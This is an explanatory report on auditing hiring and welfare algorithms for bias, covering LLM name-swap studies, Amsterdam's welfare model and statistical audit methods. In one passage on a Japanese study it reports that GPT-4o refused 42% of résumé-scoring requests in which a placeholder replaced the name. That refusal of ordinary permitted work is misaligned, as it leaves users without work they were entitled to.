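Developers have since replaced the models in that experiment, and some newer ones look better. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on about 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or gender.

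GPT-5.4-mini looked fair with a prompt that gave the company's name, the job title and the location. The prompt did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. In 2025, adding those details produced large gaps in models that had also looked fair without them. This study does not show whether they would have the same effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

The operating context includes the model itself, and in the study the bias varied between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost no racial gap. An employer whose vendor switches models without notice could end up with a different bias, or with none.

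Other 2026 studies varied the context on purpose. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the stated audience barely affected some models but moved others by 13 points. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) examined models that grade call-centre workers. Telling the model about a worker's past performance reversed up to 16.4% of its yes-or-no judgements. Past performance isn't a protected characteristic, but a call centre that adds it to the prompt has changed the system it tested.

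The best evidence on the other side comes from Japan. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked whether the preference for women found in English-language tests would also appear in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score the candidates from 1 to 10. The prompts were in Japanese and described Japanese employers.

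The models still preferred women, who scored 0.16 points higher on average, in both finance and healthcare, and also did better on "Japanese workplace cultural fit". The gap varied by model, from a clear one in GPT-4o to one in Llama 3.3 70B that could have been chance. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect because it made the male and female versions of each prompt identical, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

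This is evidence against any claim that bias is wholly unpredictable from one place to another. But the setting changed only partly, because the résumés were American ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten in the Japanese format. The effect of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale could also be large or negligible for applicants, depending on how many of them are close to the cut-off.

A lean towards women and Black candidates in tests with swapped names may not appear among an employer's real applicants. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, ran nine general models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from many industries, with names removed. GPT-4o gave high scores to 66% of Black candidates, 69% of White candidates and 77% of Asian candidates. Real candidates differ in more than their names, so this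 doesn't contradict the tests with swapped names, but an employer would find gaps like these in its own records. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product came out well ahead on Eightfold's data, which casts more doubt on the comparison between products than on the figures for GPT-4o.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

A bias test result can fail to carry over from one setting to another even within one organisation, and even when the system isn't a language model. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It scored each application on 15 items, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Because investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, the city decided to judge fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly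 flagged.

Amsterdam ran the investigating journalists' tests on its own records and gave them the totals. The journalists published their calculations in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

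The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among those that had not. When the city tried the new model on past applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

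In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot from June to August, the city's register entry from April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people for investigation than before, although its purpose was to send fewer.

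According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, given the size of the pilot, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so their own biases could have affected the figures.

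Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023 and returned to using caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city's analysis had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The case is more worrying than a misleading benchmark because the city had taken many of the steps recommended here. It had tested the model on its own applicants, using a measure chosen to fit the harm, and the result still didn't hold a year or two later.

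### What standard benchmarks can still do

The most obvious advantage of benchmarks is their lower cost. The questions already exist and a computer can mark the answers, whereas a realistic test needs suitable résumés, the employer's actual instructions and somebody who can interpret the results. The saving is mostly in staff time, because running the model costs little. Anzenberg and colleagues estimate that running 1,000 pairings through a general model cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. At those prices, the hypothetical employer could run all 1,000 of its applications twice, under different names, for at most $42.

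Benchmarks also let a buyer compare models before paying for one. Google and Anthropic have both published results on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Tang and colleagues found that models' ranks changed with the layout, so a buyer should run each model in several layouts and ignore any difference between models that is smaller than the differences between layouts.

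The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they can reveal problems before a system affects anyone. In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) propose testing models with "sensitive" prompts, which are unbiased but touch on subjects where a bad answer is likely. They read 4,500 responses from three open models and found that many were factually correct but ignored the ethical or personal side of the question, which a company would want to know before releasing a chatbot to customers. However, the study didn't follow any system after deployment to see whether the problems it warned of occurred.

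An employer learns less from a good BBQ score than from a bad one. Many BBQ questions deliberately omit the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is "unknown". *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models now give that response, which leaves few wrong answers that could reveal a bias. A screening tool can't answer "unknown" because it has to score every applicant. A bad score at least shows that the model can produce biased answers, and it gives the employer something specific to ask the vendor about.

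Deployers can also use benchmarks to decide where to look for bias. *Contextual StereoSet* suggests measuring how much a model's bias changes when one feature of the context changes, and requiring the bias to stay steady across the features that will vary in use. For example, a company with customers of all ages would check that changing the stated audience makes little difference. An employer can rerun the same benchmark whenever its vendor updates the model. A different score is an easily obtained sign that something has changed, although it won't show how the employer's own applicants are affected.

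A developer with thousands of customers cannot test every possible context. The hypothetical employer has one job to fill, one set of instructions and one cut-off, so it can test exactly those and retest whenever it changes any of them. Given what happened in Amsterdam, it should also retest when it has changed nothing, because next year's applicants may differ from this year's.

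## Testing an organisation's own decision records

The hypothetical employer doesn't need new data to start testing. Its tool has already sorted 1,000 applications, and if the records show each applicant's group as well as the result, the basic test fits in a spreadsheet. It has six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the period.
2. Define who counts as an applicant.
3. Choose the groups and the measures.
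4. Calculate the gaps.
5. State the uncertainty.
6. Look for causes by stage, site and job.

The employer should finish the first three before it looks at any results. Few teams seem to work this way. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people on AI projects at a South American software company for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* and found mostly ad hoc testing. Testing this way makes it possible to pick favourable results, even by accident. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an auditor can hide real bias by choosing the measure that suits them, and they ask auditors to report every measure they tried.

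### Choices to make before looking

The decision here is whether the tool advances an application to the recruiter. Job offers are a separate decision and need their own count. The period should begin no earlier than the last change to the model, the instructions or the cut-off, because older records come from a different system.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell audit software, criticise New York City's audit rule for letting a company use data from any place and any period. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them doubt that the applicants were New Yorkers. They recommend using only local data from the past 12 months. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026), the head of an auditing firm, adds that the data should match the industry and job level in which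 the tool is used, since it may behave differently with warehouse workers than with professionals.

The definition of an applicant can make a gap in selection rates disappear. Guidance from American agencies in 1979, quoted in FindLaw's *Defining an “Applicant” in the High Tech World* (2004), said only that the definition depends on the employer's own recruitment and selection process. Suppose an employer excludes 20 applications from group A and 100 from group B as "incomplete", none of which had advanced. The selection rates change from 30% (180 of 600) for group A and 23% (92 of 400) for group B to 31% for both (180 of 580 and 92 of 300). Excluding these applicants is reasonable if they never attached a résumé. But if "incomplete" means that they had a gap in their employment history, the employer has removed people whose treatment the test was meant to check.

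The employer should also name one main comparison in advance, here the selection rates of A and B, and list any others as secondary.

### What the significance test says

The main comparison is 30% against 23%. To see how easily chance could produce a gap that large, the employer divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap between two groups of this size:

z = (0.30 − 0.23) ÷ √[0.272 × 0.728 × (1/600 + 1/400)] = 0.07 ÷ 0.0287 ≈ 2.4

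The 0.272 is the selection rate for all 1,000 applicants, and 0.728 is the rejection rate. This calculation is the two-proportion test, which the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, a US Labor Department agency, describes as its standard method for pools of 30 or more people. The agency's *Employee Selection Procedures*, last updated in 2019, counts a z of 2.0 or more as statistically significant. For smaller pools the agency uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly from the counts.

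A z of 2.4 means that if the tool advanced both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap of at least 7 points in either direction would turn up about 1.5% of the time. It doesn't mean the tool has a 1.5% chance of being fair. It also doesn't show what caused the gap or whether the gap is large enough to matter. An employer with 50,000 applicants in each group would get a z of about 3.5 from rates of 30% and 29%, a gap few people would worry about. OFCCP generally pursued a case only if the gap was also practically significant.

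A confidence interval shows the plausible size of the gap. For the impact ratio, the employer works with logarithms, because ratios are lopsided (they can't fall below zero but can rise without limit). The standard error of the logarithm is

√(0.70/180 + 0.77/92) ≈ 0.111

where each fraction is a group's rejection rate divided by the number of its members who advanced. The logarithm of 0.77 is about −0.266. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.483 to −0.049, which converts back to ratios of 0.62 to 0.95.

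The ratio among these 1,000 people is exactly 0.77. The interval estimates the ratio the tool would produce in the long run with applicants like these, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. The method assumes that the applications are independent, so an employer should remove duplicates first.

The interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence of some gap. But it contains 0.80, so the employer can't tell whether the long-run ratio passes the four-fifths rule. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) treats these as separate questions and tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance instead of whether it exceeds zero. It offers a strict test for formally declaring a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious error, and more sensitive tests for early warning, where missing a problem is worse. The employer's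 0.77 is only 0.4 standard errors below 0.80, which is far too little for a formal finding but worth following up as an early warning.

### How many applications the test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give the formulas in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

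n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 30% and 23%, n is 7.85 × 0.387 ÷ 0.0049, or about 620.

| Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 290 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.77 | 620 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 1,250 |
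| 30% | 28% | 0.93 | 8,080 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed. The size of the smaller group also matters more than the total. If only one applicant in ten belonged to group B, the employer would need about 3,200 applications to detect the 7-point gap, compared with 1,240 if the groups were the same size.

With 600 and 400 applicants, the employer had about a 70% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, z would have been about 0.8, too small to be statistically significant.

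This makes it risky to read "no significant gap" as "fair". *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that issues a certificate of fairness whenever the interval for the gap includes zero, so an employer with very little data could easily get one. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may want to reverse the test. The employer would then assume that the gap is too large unless the whole interval lay within its tolerance, so having less data would make the test harder to pass.

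Proving that a gap exceeds a tolerance can take a lot of data when the two are close. Suppose the employer tolerates a gap of 6 points, which is about what the four-fifths rule allows when group A's rate is 30%. Showing that a true gap of 7 points exceeds this takes about 30,000 applicants per group, because the formula divides by the square of the 1-point difference. Few employers will ever have that many applicants for one job, so records often can't settle whether the true ratio is 0.77 or 0.81.

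### Intersecting groups and many comparisons

The employer should also look at combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age together, but the groups will soon become very small. Suppose 40 of its applicants are women over 50 from group B, and the tool advances 6 of them. Their selection rate is 15%, about half the 28% for everyone else, but z is only 1.8. If the tool had advanced one fewer, z would have been 2.1.

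Some groups are too small for any gap to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 people for the result to be significant. The hypothetical employer rejects 73%, so by similar arithmetic it could reject everyone in a group of 11 without the result being significant.

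A fixed limit on the gap between groups is not much help without a statistical test. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of incomes, and split each dataset at random 20 times. They flagged any group whose rate differed from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. This rule flagged one small group in about half of the splits, although the splits differed only by chance. For a very large group, it missed a small gap that was clearly not due to chance. For small groups they recommend a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a starting assumption about the rates and gives a usable, though often very wide, interval at any sample size.

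Another approach multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this relaxes the standard as a group gets smaller. New York City's exemption for groups below 2% of the data could leave out many people. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino use, eight of the 16 combinations of race and sex each make up less than 2% of the city's population, and together they include about 346,000 people. For such groups, an employer can combine several years of records if the system hasn't changed, and read some of the rejected applications.

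Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If the employer makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each one to 0.25%. The main gap, between A and B, has a p-value of 1.5% and would not meet that threshold. This is a good reason to name the main comparison in advance and apply the correction only to the others.

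The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe. The employer ranks its 20 results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance, then compares the first with a limit of 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It flags the last result that meets its limit and everything ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, so it is useful for deciding where to investigate. Tang, Xie and Zhu prove that it works with their strict test in large samples, but only for groups that don't overlap, as "women" and "women over 50" do.

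### Stages, sites and jobs

The next step is to find where the gap arises. Under the federal selection guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an employer whose whole selection process has an adverse impact should evaluate each component separately. The EEOC is withdrawing those guidelines, but the advice is still sensible.

Testing the tool's output separately from the recruiter's decisions is worthwhile even if the final figures look equal. Suppose the tool advances 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 92 of 400 from group B, and the recruiter then interviews 90 from group A and 60 from group B. Both groups have an interview rate of 15% because the recruiter has made up for the tool's gap, perhaps without knowing it, and the gap may return when someone else takes over. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the reverse problem from their own audits, where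 an audit of the model alone would have missed that people's decisions after the model's output significantly changed the outcome.

Differences between sites and jobs can be more misleading. Suppose the 1,000 applications were for the same post at two branches, and the suburban branch attracted applicants with more experience.

| Branch | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 152 of 400 (38%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
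| City | 28 of 200 (14%) | 52 of 300 (17%) |
| Both | 180 of 600 (30%) | 92 of 400 (23%) |

Group B does better at each branch but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because most of group B applied to the branch where the tool advanced few people from either group. Pooling the branches can also hide a gap. If the tool advances 50% of A and 40% of B at one branch, and 20% of A and 10% of B at the other, B is 10 percentage points behind at both. But if a third of A and two-thirds of B apply to the first branch, both groups have an overall rate of 30%.

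The employer can't tell from the arithmetic alone which set of figures to believe. If applicants chose their branch freely, the comparison within branches is the better guide to how the tool treats them. If the employer assigned people to branches, or advertised the suburban one mainly to group A, the pooled gap reflects the employer's own actions. The employer should report both sets of figures and find out how people came to apply where they did.

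### Adjusting for qualifications

Employers usually want to adjust for qualifications as well as branch, by comparing people who are similarly qualified. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of this among its definitions of fairness, called conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who match on "legitimate factors".

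Staff rated 300 people from A and 160 from B as qualified, and the tool advanced 50% and 44% of them respectively. The z for this gap is only 1.3, and the 95% interval runs from 3 points in B's favour to 16 points in A's. The employer therefore has good evidence that its tool advances people from group B at a lower rate overall, but only weak evidence that it does so among qualified people. To detect a true gap of the observed size with 80% power, the employer would need about 1,000 qualified people from each group, or about 2,000 applications from A and 2,500 from B at the current base rates.

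Adjustment is right when the job needs the factor and the employer has measured it fairly. Otherwise it can hide discrimination. Suppose 200 of the 400 applicants from group B were actually qualified, but the staff wrongly marked down 40 of them. Half of each group is then qualified, and a tool that identified qualified people equally well in both groups would have advanced 30% of each. The tool therefore caused the whole shortfall of 28 people from group B. The adjusted analysis would attribute only 12 of them to the tool, because it relies on the biased ratings.

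An extreme case is adjusting for the tool's own score. Whether someone advances depends only on whether they score above the cut-off, so people with the same score never show a gap in outcomes, however biased the scores are. Prior salary and a previous manager's appraisal are less obvious examples, since both may carry earlier discrimination into the analysis.

A factor can also be accurate but wrong to adjust for. If a tool marks down career gaps, which more women have, adjusting for those gaps would shrink or hide the difference that a disparate-impact claim is about. Any report should therefore give the unadjusted figures first, then the adjusted ones with a reason for each factor. Asking staff to rate the applications again with the names removed is an easy but imperfect check on the ratings.

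### Testing again after a change

When the vendor updates the model or the employer edits the prompt, the best test is to run the same stored applications through the old and new versions. Because the applicants are the same in both runs, only changed decisions can alter either group's selection rate. The employer should use recent applications that nobody used to make the update.

Suppose the new version advances 27% of group A and 24% of group B. The gap has shrunk from 7 points to 3, and the impact ratio has risen to 0.89, but only 4 more people from group B advance, while 18 fewer from group A do. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend reporting each group's own rates for this reason. They compared updated and unchanged models on US census records and found that updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people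 by 0.7 points, even though the rate for Black people rose. When they weighted the same records by the number of people each one represented, the gap grew by 0.5 points, although the predictions were the same.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when an audit records only the size of a gap and not its direction, as many do. Chance differences in either direction then count as positive, which makes small gaps look bigger than they are. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the audit will report an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging more periods doesn't correct the error and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

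The choice of statistical method also affects an audit's conclusions. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu calculated intervals from the same data in two common ways. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of those 43 were findings that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. They advise deciding in advance how large a change must be to count, and accepting "inconclusive" as an answer.

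Testing the tool on a new applicant pool is harder, because the employer has to wait for next year's applicants. If the same numbers of people apply and the ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.85, the z for the change is only about 0.7, which is too small to be good evidence of a real improvement.

Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. An employer that tests a separate batch of applications every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool has no gap. Checking a running total after every decision causes the same problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports simulations in which a standard method designed to give false alarms 10% of the time quickly exceeded that rate under continuous monitoring.

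One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the allowed chance of a false alarm each month, starting at 2.5%. This keeps the total for the year below 5%. By the sixth month, however, the limit is 0.08%, so the test would flag only a very large gap.

Chugg and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. The employer starts with an imaginary $1 and pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B. Before seeing each pair's results, it bets, say, 20% of its money that the A applicant will do better. If only the A applicant advances, its money grows by 20%. If only the B applicant advances, its money shrinks by 20%, and otherwise nothing changes. If both groups advance at the same rate, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The employer can therefore check after every pair and flag a possible gap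 if the money reaches $20.

If the true rates are 30% and 23%, the money grows by about 0.6% per pair. Reaching $20 typically takes about 480 pairs, but this employer has only enough applicants from group B for 400. The actual method adjusts the stake as results come in and can bet in either direction. In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, it kept false alarms within the stated limit and usually detected real gaps sooner than repeated ordinary tests with a correction.

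The betting test can also detect a gap that opens later, after a model update or a shift in who applies. Chugg and colleagues showed this by replacing a fair model with an unfair one partway through a run. An alarm isn't guaranteed if the gap closes again. To estimate how large a gap is, which the betting test doesn't do, an employer could use the monitors that Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, which update an estimate of the bias after every decision. Some of these monitors have error limits that hold at all times together, and others have limits that hold only at each time separately. An employer that checks the estimate every day and acts when it looks bad needs limits that hold at all times together.

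## When group membership or the right answer is unknown

The tests on decision records require the employer to know each applicant's group, and some also require it to know who was qualified. Many organisations know neither, sometimes because the law forbids them to ask. Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) that American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where they must. France does not collect racial statistics, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026).

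### Asking, looking up and estimating

The most direct method is to ask people which group they belong to, but few may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's voluntary survey covers about 6% of its US members. At that rate, the hypothetical employer would get 60 answers from its 1,000 applicants, but it needs about 620 people in each group to detect a 7-point gap reliably. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. The LinkedIn team's statistical correction for this got the direction of the bias right but not its size.

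An organisation can also look up people's group membership in existing records. Xin and colleagues could study car insurance premiums by race because North Carolina's public voter file includes each voter's name and self-reported race. But few states' records would allow an employer to do the same, and the method misses people who never registered to vote. The employer would also learn something that an applicant may have chosen not to disclose.

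The remaining option is to estimate. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of group B nationwide, but to only 1 in every 1,000 members of group A. Then

Pr(B | surname, neighbourhood) = (0.40 × 0.003) ÷ (0.40 × 0.003 + 0.60 × 0.001) = 0.67

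The surname alone pointed to group A, but adding the address changed the answer. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the real example of a person named Diaz in zip code 90403, who has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

The formula assumes that within a group, surnames have nothing to do with where people live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this assumption fails for broad categories. The census counts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent as "Asian", but these groups differ in their surnames and in where they live. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of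 their rarer names.

### How estimation errors change the gap

Suppose the employer uses BISG to assign each applicant to the more likely group, and it misclassifies 120 people from A and 120 from B. It assigns the other 76% of applicants correctly.

| Groups used | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 30% | 23% | 7 points | 0.77 |
| Estimated, errors unrelated to who advances | 28.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 points | 0.88 |
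| Estimated, errors that follow neighbourhood | 32% | 20% | 12 points | 0.63 |

In the second row, each estimated group mixes people from both real groups, so the estimated gap is half the real one and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. In the third row, the people from B whom the method misplaces live mainly among A and advance at 30%, perhaps because they went to better-funded schools. The rest of B advances at 20%. The misplaced people from A also advance at 20%, like their neighbours, while the rest of A advances at 32.5%. The estimated gap is therefore much larger than the real one.

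Both effects appeared when Xin and colleagues tested the method, with first names added, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average premium for their zip code, age and sex, so location mattered more than it would in most decisions. The method labelled 32% of Black voters as White. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Blending alone would have cut this gap to $1.71, but the gap between the estimated groups was $3.42 because the errors were related to neighbourhood and so to price. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too small, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

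An analyst can avoid assigning each person to a single group by counting someone with a 67% probability of belonging to B as two-thirds of a B applicant. McCartan and colleagues show that this approach tends to understate gaps, because race often affects outcomes in ways that name and address don't capture. In North Carolina, it estimated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a smaller discrepancy in small-business lending, where weighting by BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 points and identifying race from photographs, which is also error-prone, gave 2.3.

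McCartan and colleagues' correction raised the voter estimate to 48.5 points. The correction assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. That is reasonable for party registration, but not when a language model reads the names on résumés and may respond to them.

An organisation can also report bounds, meaning the full range of gaps that fit the data. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 67% probability of belonging to B, 67 of them do, and 25 of the 100 advanced. All 25 could be from A, or all from B, so B's selection rate could be anything from 0% to 37%. If 95 of the 100 belonged to B, at least 20 of the 25 must have come from B, and the range would narrow to between 21% and 26%. Bounds are most useful where names and addresses separate the groups well.

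### Keeping the data safe

Osoba and colleagues list several dangers of holding such data. Someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or reuse the data to discriminate, and users may lose trust in the company. At LinkedIn, one team therefore holds the race estimates and another holds the AI system's results. Encryption lets them calculate group averages without seeing each other's records, and LinkedIn deletes the individual estimates afterwards. It also randomly changes some of the self-reported answers before using them, so nobody can be certain what any member said.

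These measures protect privacy but don't correct the estimates. A small employer could copy the simplest part by keeping applicants' answers in a separate file that recruiters can't open.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, deployers were included because their actions can also cause bias.

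A deployer may use the data only "exceptionally" and where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct certain biases. These are biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The deployer must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect it.
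- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The deployer's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

An employer in the EU that compares selection rates by ethnicity could probably meet the first condition, because it can't learn from invented applicants how its real ones fared. The fourth condition looks awkward for an employer that wants an outside auditor to work on the raw records. The fifth may require it to collect the data again for a later test. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid these conditions, since the estimates are still data about a person's ethnic origin.

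Sex and age aren't special categories, so an employer doesn't need Article 4a to test for bias by either. The article also doesn't require testing. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" condition and to define the scope of the permission clearly.

### Outcomes for rejected applicants

An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done, a problem known as selective labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give other examples in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*: a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, and a court sees misconduct only from defendants it released. The problem affects error rates but not selection rates (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026).

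Suppose the employer's staff had never reread the applications, and the employer knew only that 150 of the 180 people who advanced from A were qualified, and 70 of the 92 from B. Any number of the 308 people it rejected from B might have been qualified, so the true positive rate for B, the share of qualified people who advance, could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. For A, the range is 26% to 100%. If the employer assumes that between 20% and 40% of the rejected applicants in each group were qualified, the ranges narrow to 47–64% for A and 36–53% for B. These ranges still overlap, so the employer can't tell which group has the lower true positive rate.

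Liu and colleagues prove that an analyst can sometimes use bounds to construct a tool that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. The method would be useful to an employer looking for a less discriminatory alternative, but the researchers have not yet applied it to real data.

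A common shortcut is to predict the missing outcomes from accepted people with similar records. This works only if the records capture everything that affects both selection and performance. Liu and colleagues' version also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. A fixed cut-off violates this requirement because nobody below it advances.

The employer could fix that by advancing some rejected applicants at random. If it advanced 100 of the 308 from group B and found that 29 were qualified, it could estimate that between about 67 and 112 of the 308 were qualified, and that B's true positive rate was between 38% and 51%. The recruiter would have to deal with the 71 unqualified applicants. A lender that did the same would lose money and leave some borrowers with debts they couldn't repay, and a court that released high-risk defendants at random could endanger other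 people.

Expert relabelling is safer. Experienced staff reread a random sample of rejected applications, ideally with the names removed. At ten minutes each, 200 applications would take about 33 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But the staff can only give an opinion on how someone would have performed, and their ratings may be biased too.

### Success rates among the people accepted

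Outcomes exist only for people the system accepted. The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test" that compares how well those people do in each group. He reasoned that if accepted applicants from group B do better than those from A, the employer must have demanded more of B.

At the hypothetical employer, 83% of the applicants who advanced from group A were qualified, compared with 76% from group B. The outcome test would suggest that the tool is lenient towards group B, yet it advances a smaller share of B's qualified applicants than of A's.

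The test goes wrong because a success rate describes the average accepted person, while a double standard affects people close to the cut-off. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay and in the other 64%, because more of the first group is far above the cut-off. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that the test gave misleading results for this reason in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

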